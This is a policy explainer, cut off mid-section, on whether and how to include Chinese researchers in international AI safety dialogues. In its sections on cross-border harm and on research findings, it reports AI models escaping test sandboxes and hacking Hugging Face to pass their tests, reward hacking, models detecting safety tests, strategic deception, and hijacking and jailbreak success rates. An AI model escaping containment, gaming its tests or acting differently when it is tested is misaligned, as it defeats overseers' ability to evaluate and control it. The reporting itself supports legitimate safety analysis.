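# Whether and how to include Chinese researchers in international technical dialogues on AI safety

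## Who are the Chinese researchers in question, and what forums could they join?

A technical dialogue on AI safety is a one-off or recurring meeting where researchers from several countries discuss the safety of AI systems as a scientific question. China matters to these meetings because Chinese companies and laboratories train some of the world's most capable AI models, and a large share of the world's AI researchers work there. But people disagree politically about whether to invite these researchers, above all in the United States, whose government treats China as its main rival in AI.

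In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which commits them to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

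A network did follow, but without China. The US Commerce Department convened it in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports that individual Chinese experts nonetheless joined some of the San Francisco meetings. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute,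 AISI, lists the same ten members when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026.

### What the words mean

Technical AI safety is research in computer science, engineering and mathematics that aims to make AI systems safe, or to make rules about them enforceable. Examples include training a model to refuse to help make a bioweapon and building a device that would let an inspector check what a data center has been computing. Deciding what the rules should say is a separate subject, usually called policy or governance, although the same people often take part in discussions of both.

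Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, cause the most worry. The Bletchley text identifies two sources of danger in them, deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run or modify the model on their own machines. These leading Chinese models are not far behind the American ones. According to Lawfare, a joint US and British evaluation found Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, roughly level with US frontier models of about six months earlier.

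An evaluation, in this sense, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether a model gives usable advice on making a dangerous chemical or helps a novice launch a cyberattack. They need some skill at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task, because a clumsy test can make a capable model look harmless. Evaluation is core work for the best-known AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley, and ten jurisdictions had launched one by February 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

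Translation complicates the question because Mandarin has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. DigiChina points out that Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* predates the present AI safety community. A Chinese document on "AI safety" may therefore be about a model escaping human control, hackers, or text that the Communist Party does not want people to read. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run *anquan* assessments, and Singer and colleagues find that these focus on politically sensitive content.

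### The institutions and the people

Most of the Chinese experts whom foreigners meet at safety dialogues come from a handful of institutions, and nearly all of these depend on the state in some way. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026), the largest are government bodies or government-backed, and none has safety as its main business. The field is growing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks it, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

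The first researchers to consider are those at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's top universities for science and engineering. Tsinghua has long had close ties with foreign universities. It is also close to China's leadership, since Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and the country's leaders often take advice from academics. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, lists a Tsinghua address and phone number as its contact details.

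Four of the people whose names recur in this subject work at Tsinghua University, but only two are technical people. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. He heads the university's College of AI, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. He is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Yao has also voiced his worries within China, saying of advanced AI at a 2024 conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts that he and Yao both publicly called in July 2024 for China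 to set up an AI safety institute. In a lecture published in March 2026, Zhang raised his rating of the risk that someone uses AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "low" to "medium".

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 he chaired the government advisory body whose ethical norms for AI called for keeping it always under human control. Fu Ying, a diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Neither does technical research, but both have warned repeatedly about extreme risks from AI and know the officials who would have to act on a technical finding.

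Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's research academy. He works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and he briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks in 2023. He sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI governance policy and has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is roughly a municipal counterpart to a national AI safety institute and appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. CnAISDA listed the Institute of Automation among its members at its launch, but not Beijing-AISI.

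Shanghai AI Lab is probably the closest to what Westerners would consider a technical counterpart. It is backed by the government, exists mainly to help the Chinese AI industry, and trains its own family of models, InternLM. But it has a dedicated safety program, which accounts for about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the US and British AI safety institutes, recommends the lab as a partner for technical research and evaluations. It cites, among other things, the lab's SALAD-Bench, a test set that covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about severe AI risks, including loss of control.

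Zhou also holds a post much closer to the state. Since March 2026 he has chaired the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee within China's national standards body that drafts the country's main AI safety standards. His vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state center for evaluating information security, and CAICT, a ministry think tank. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for stronger international cooperation and suggested that countries might explore ways to recognize each other's evaluation results, according to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

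The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is part of the government, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI products for companies since 2018, and Elmgren and Guest suspect that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell. Its tests use the word *anquan* broadly. One platform checks for gender bias, violations of "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights" by the AI. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to its safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

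Two other state-backed laboratories come up often. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models and hosts a yearly conference where Chinese and foreign safety researchers speak. Peng Cheng Lab has also published work on AI safety, but Elmgren and Guest considered it a less suitable partner because of its close links to the Chinese military.

Concordia AI is the main exception to the pattern, since it is neither a ministry body nor a university. It tests models independently and publishes the results. In July 2026 it launched a second version of its risk monitoring platform, and its *AI Safety in China* then reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI also brings people together, working with state institutions to do so. It has collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT and worked on frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab. Such organizations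 are scarce, which ChinaTalk attributes more to a lack of funding than to a lack of interest. A 2016 law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and another requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of public-security authorities.

The remaining group is researchers at companies, which train most of the frontier models and so employ the people who know them most directly. The well-known companies are Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The phone maker Xiaomi joined them in September 2026, when its MiMo-V2.6 ranked first among open-weight models on one independent ranking, according to Colville's *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought*. These are commercial firms, but the government has influence over them. DeepSeek's chief executive met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang within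 weeks of releasing the model that made the company famous. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls that would require companies to get a license before sending their most advanced models abroad. One of the thresholds is two trillion parameters, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a size that Moonshot and Qwen have already reached. The firms' record with safety forums is uneven. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the international safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, but DeepSeek did not join the second round of a similar Chinese pledge, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

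### The forums

Diplomats distinguish between Track 1, talks between governments, and Track 2, talks between experts who speak for themselves. Each can contribute to the other. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security with Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits this dialogue with helping to prepare the US-China government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

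Some forums fit neither label because governments choose the experts, who then write as individuals. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. China is again among the countries that nominated panel members for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to it. The United Nations also has a scientific panel, and the General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

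Academic conferences are the most ordinary place for researchers to meet, but Chinese participation in them became contested in 2026. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, a leading AI conference barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers in late March, citing a US sanctions list, and the China Association for Science and Technology and several other scientific groups announced a boycott. Chinese researchers also take part in smaller conferences on AI safety. Concordia AI helped run a workshop on open-weight models at one in Paris in February, before the dispute.

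The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026).

| Kind of forum | Examples | Do Chinese experts take part, as of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' meetings | IDAIS; Track 2 dialogues such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua | Yes, as conveners as well as guests |
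| Expert reports | *International AI Safety Report*; the UN scientific panel | Yes, in both |
| Academic conferences | The large machine-learning conferences; smaller ones on AI safety | Yes, but one leading conference barred some scholars and Chinese societies called a boycott |
| Networks of institutes | The Network | No. China is not a member, though individuals joined some sessions in 2024 |
| Government talks | The US-China dialogue; the AI summits since Bletchley | Officials do. Experts attend when their government sends them, as at Bletchley |

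China also hosts forums that foreigners attend. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Bengio spoke at a safety forum organized by Concordia AI, with Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan also on the program. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that in the same week 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

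## What is gained by including Chinese experts?

Rival states sometimes work together on technologies they are competing over. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. One country may be unable to control a risk or pay for a project alone. Rivals may also want to make each other's behavior more predictable, and a country that is ahead can gain by giving a safety technique away. The case for including Chinese experts in AI safety dialogues draws on most of these reasons. It consists of five separate arguments, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

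### Harm that crosses borders

A model can do damage far from where it was trained. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives the example of someone in the United States, China or a third country who uses AI to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks. If that is right, neither government can protect its people by supervising only its own companies, and each has an interest in the safety of the other's models. The argument for dialogue also requires that meetings between researchers help make models safer.

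It is hard to dispute that AI risks cross borders. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Models have also caused trouble without an attacker directing them. Over the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organizations' websites. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the British AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' sites. The US government accepts at least some of this. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would agree on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to ChinaFile's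 *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*.

Governments can act on a shared danger without talking to each other, so the premise that they need to meet is weak. China has begun to act, apparently out of self-interest alone. Its draft export controls of October include a ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive abilities.

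But a company that wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model also has to know how. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data when it built a recent model, yet the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. Removing an ability is a technical problem, and foreign researchers who have tried it might have useful advice for Moonshot.

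### Open weights and weak safeguards

Chinese models are good, and anyone can download many of the best ones. This gives people in other countries a more specific reason to care about the models' safety than the argument about borders, which would hold even if the models were mediocre. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, a US company that hosts a large public library of models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The models are also getting closer to the frontier. UK AISI estimated that the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026, the Chinese GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability,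 compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

The most cited figures on Chinese safeguards come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025. CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines rather than through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't reflect any filters that a provider might add.

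Two of the results concern safeguards. In one set of tests, the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks for a user, while an attacker inserted instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed the attacker's instructions 12 times as often as agents built on US frontier models. Agents that did so sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials, all within a simulation. In the other set, testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

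The two results measure different failures, though writers often treat them as one. The first failure harms the model's user, while the second helps a user who wants to harm others. The US government published both results, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the release to announce that "American AI dominates". That does not make the numbers wrong, though they are also more than a year old.

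More recent results, for a model from a different Chinese company, are mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, with no stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

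*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. So the model with weaker safeguards was also less capable, but it could already compromise a small, poorly protected business's network if someone gave it initial access.

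Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so training it to refuse more often will not stop a competent attacker. Measures the developer takes before release matter more, such as removing dangerous knowledge, delaying publication of the weights, or never publishing them. Only the developer can take these measures, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. This is the best reason to talk to people at Chinese companies in particular.

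Many in Washington conclude from the same evidence that the United States should defend itself instead. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, makes six recommendations, including faster government assessments of Chinese models, a classified testing program and monthly meetings with allies. None involves talking to Chinese developers. The House committee wants an American open-weight alternative. These measures may well protect American networks from the Chinese models running inside them, but they do less to protect against an attacker who runs a Chinese model somewhere else.

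Keeping Chinese models out also has a drawback, as an incident at Hugging Face showed in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them pass their tests. When the company tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed.

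The incident is a weak argument for dialogue, though. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately, and it did not have to speak to anyone at Z.ai to get one. Also, GLM-5.2 was useful because it would handle exploit code, which CAISI had counted against it.

### What Chinese researchers have found

Chinese institutions run their own tests of AI models, and outsiders might learn from the results. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models in seven risk areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Crossing a "yellow line" was an early warning that a model needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a "red line" meant the danger was intolerable and development or deployment should stop. No model crossed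 a red line, but the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several would engage in strategic deception, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks such risks over time. Its first version tested models from Chinese and American companies in four areas (hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and condensed the results into a risk index for each. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the early findings. Over a year, the highest index recorded rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low indices throughout, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes that later subsided in some areas. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and published results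 in which American models came out safer than Chinese ones, so it is probably not just favoring Chinese companies.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while progress on safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, several models had crossed a key threshold under version 2.0 of the platform. A new version of a test can raise or lower an index even if the models have barely changed, so the severalfold rise under version 2.0 may not be comparable with the earlier percentages.

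State bodies also have test results. CAICT, the ministry think tank, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT rated 15 models but did not publish most of their names, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* shows. Foreign evaluators would presumably like to know which models did badly.

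Researchers in both countries are also stuck on some of the same problems. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a June paper by Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained hard toward an imperfect goal. OpenAI named it as a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face. Another shared problem is that models notice when someone is testing them and behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on one measure of this. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. If an evaluator in either country solved this problem, both countries would benefit.

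Most of this work is public, but papers leave out a lot that Chinese researchers could share in a dialogue, including failed attempts and many details of how testers got a model to perform. Much of the work confirms what American developers had already found in their own models, which is still useful. A Chinese official will probably take a warning about deceptive models more seriously when it comes from a Chinese state laboratory.

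American and Chinese researchers seem to think contact is worthwhile, judging by how often they write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and kept that position afterwards.

These data have limits. Most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author. The series excludes 2023 and 2024, when governments began to take frontier models seriously, because the data for those years were incomplete. It classifies authors by their organization's country, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American, and a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each. The number of joint papers also cannot show whether any of them made a model safer, or whether the authors would have done just as well separately.

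### What each side believes about the other

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer would each gladly spend six more months testing a model, but only if the other does the same. Both will wait if each is confident that the other will, but if each expects the other to rush, both will rush and end up with a result they like less. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A mistaken belief about the other side can cause the worse result even when neither developer is reckless, and contact between the two sides might correct that belief.

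Beliefs about China influence American decisions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Some people also doubt that China cares about safety at all. Remler describes China's AI rules as a tool of political control rather than safety in the Western sense. Someone who has heard only that account will not expect a Chinese lab to delay a model because it is dangerous. Talking with Andrew Yao, or with the engineers who test models at Shanghai AI Lab, might change their mind.

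The pessimists could be right. AI Frontiers reported in late 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Developers on both sides may also prefer to get ahead whatever their rivals do. In that case, learning that a rival is careful would give a developer no reason to slow down, and might even tempt it to go faster.

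Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as about to catch up. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to evidence. The belief concerns how fast Chinese labs are rather than how careful they are, but people who have dismissed a year of benchmarks may also dismiss a good workshop. Dialogues will probably change the minds of those who attend, but that matters only to the extent that their managers and governments listen to them.

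### Insight into Chinese capabilities and fears

Even someone who expects no cooperation from China might want to talk to its researchers to learn what they can do and what worries them, both of which are hard to see from outside. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether a Chinese lab would tell the public if one of its models did what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. Many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. A 2025 regulation requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, though the United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure rule either. Z.ai for a time kept a public list of the software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that later findings would go through state databases.

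The labs' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. No paper reports an escape from a properly secured sandbox. An outsider cannot tell whether no escape has happened or whether one has happened and nobody has written about it.

It is even harder to tell what Chinese leaders fear. Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but DigiChina's *Forum* illustrates that specialists who follow the leadership are still unsure what exactly concerns it. CAICT accepts that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. Readers of a published document can't ask follow-up questions, but a visiting scientist could ask which test result would change that ranking.

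Outsiders can already learn a good deal without a dialogue, from company documents and downloadable models. When Z.ai and MiniMax went public, their filings gave outsiders a new view of how the companies talk about safety, according to *AI Safety in China #25*. CAISI learned what GLM-5.2 would and would not do by downloading it. Researchers who come to a dialogue may not be free to discuss an incident in China, and they will also learn about their hosts. For now, testing a model's weights is probably a better way to learn about its capabilities than asking its developers. But Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights in November 2026. If other companies do the same, outsiders will lose their best way of checking and will depend more on what Chinese researchers are willing to tell them.

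### Is Chinese safety work too thin to be worth the contact?

A skeptic could still doubt that China has enough safety research to justify the trouble, and there is evidence for that view. CnAISDA, the Chinese coalition, did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it. Even *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, which favors cooperation, says that China lacks the United States' technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks. CAISI also found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking, or hacking ability.

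Chinese work on AI safety has been growing quickly, however. Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety in the spring of 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the monthly count had almost quadrupled by April 2026. *AI Safety in China #23* covers recent work on agents that deceive, weaknesses in how models use tools, and the risk that models copy themselves. A standards committee has published a 90-page study of AI agent safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI reports that ByteDance has set up a safety department and that DeepSeek has described how it limits reward hacking in its agents.

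How companies handle their own products is better evidence than a count of papers, which doesn't measure the papers' quality. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Before the release, it also warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The delay was short, but the government's export ban cannot explain it, because the ban was proposed about two months later.

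Thin safety work would also affect the five arguments differently. Foreigners would have less to learn from Chinese findings, but the problem of open weights would be worse, since companies would go on releasing strong models with even less idea of how to make them safe. Foreign experts would do more of the teaching and get less in return, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation can improve a rival's capabilities. The benefit also depends on who is invited. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have test results to compare with those of a foreign institute, and Z.ai has recent experience of delaying a dangerous model. CnAISDA's staff may have little to offer an evaluator except introductions to its members.

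## What are the risks of engaging researchers who work under China's system of government?

The Communist Party has authority over the universities, state laboratories and companies that employ nearly all of China's AI safety researchers. Critics of dialogue therefore worry that Chinese participants cannot speak freely, that what they learn will reach the army or a competitor, and that Beijing will use the meetings for its own ends. The evidence is far stronger for some of these worries than for others, and Chinese scholars have similar worries about the United States.

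### Can Chinese participants speak freely?

Participants in a Track 2 dialogue in theory speak for themselves. But a Chinese professor who embarrasses the government abroad could lose funding, a seat on an advisory committee or permission to travel, and so has reason to avoid some subjects and repeat the official position on others. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones on average, and warned that this might limit what they could say, but did not consider it a reason to leave them out. Soviet scientists faced much the same pressures at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings about nuclear weapons that began during the Cold War.

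Participants may also carry messages for their government. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held a Track 2 meeting on AI in Singapore. Between sessions, a delegate from a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic's representatives to give Beijing access to Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, reports that the request alarmed the White House. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said he was not familiar with the exchange.

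The officials' view is plausible, though they gave no public evidence for it. Even if they are right, governments have long used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas before formal talks, so a message of this kind is fairly normal. It does harm mainly when the listener mistakes it for the speaker's personal opinion. Nobody in Singapore seems to have made that mistake, and the delegate did not get the model.

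Limits on speech matter more for some topics than for others. When a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab describes a new test for deception, foreign scientists can check the claim by running the test on an open-weight model. They cannot check a claim about what the Chinese leadership fears in the same way. A meeting about test methods can therefore be useful even if participants speak very cautiously, but a meeting about Chinese policy may produce little beyond what official outlets such as the People's Daily have already published. American participants also hold back, because AI companies keep many things secret. Anthropic, for example, would not discuss the Singapore request with reporters. But American participants rarely have to fear their own government for what they say at a workshop.

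### Where the information goes

Anything said at a dialogue may reach people who were not there. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to help with the state's intelligence work. Even without an order, a researcher may brief a ministry or talk to a colleague who trains models. Guest and colleagues describe three ways that spreading technical know-how could do harm. Companies might stop letting their people attend. Progress at the frontier might speed up, leaving less time to prepare for it. And more developers would be able to build dangerous systems, making it harder for all of them to agree on precautions.

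Some of this information sharing is the purpose of the meeting, though. Anyone who wants Moonshot to remove dangerous knowledge from its models would want it to get advice on how to do it. The risk is that some advice also makes models more capable, and this risk is much higher for some research topics than others.

People who think China will exploit any contact now have prominent evidence. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent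 millions of requests to models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, spreading them over many accounts and platforms to avoid detection. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models. The agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

Anthropic had already made a similar allegation against three Chinese labs, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. After the agencies published their advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

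Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology. The embassy in Washington called the distillation claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The Commerce Ministry said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the three agencies accept that it has legitimate uses, but this does not answer the more specific charge that the companies used proxies and disguised accounts to get access that the American developers had denied them.

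Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is weak evidence against inviting professors. The companies allegedly got what they wanted through middlemen, and they could have done so without any workshops. Companies that can send Claude millions of questions have little need to attend conferences to learn about it.

Some Chinese academics have even published evidence that supports the American side. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study in which a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences jailbroke Chinese models to see whether they had learned from foreign ones. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model can pick up such answers from web pages that contain another model's output, so they do not prove deliberate copying. Still, researchers at a state academy published a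 result in early 2025 that embarrassed two of the country's best-known AI companies. Publishing such a result might be harder now that the Foreign Ministry has taken a position.

The US government has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba of stealing from the people they would meet in a dialogue. This is awkward for anyone whose reason for wanting dialogue is open-weight models. The accusation also complicates engagement with academics, because Chinese universities and companies have close ties. Z.ai, for example, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory.

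### Links to the armed forces and surveillance

A foreign scientist might help a Chinese laboratory with harmless research while a neighboring team works on weapons or on cameras that track dissidents. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China aims to let its armed forces draw on civilian research, so an institution's civilian name is not much reassurance.

Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026 and found many authors with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers from a PLA unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, using an older OpenAI model. Engineers at a state-owned electronics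 group compressed models to run inside street cameras and pick out faces in poorly lit crowds.

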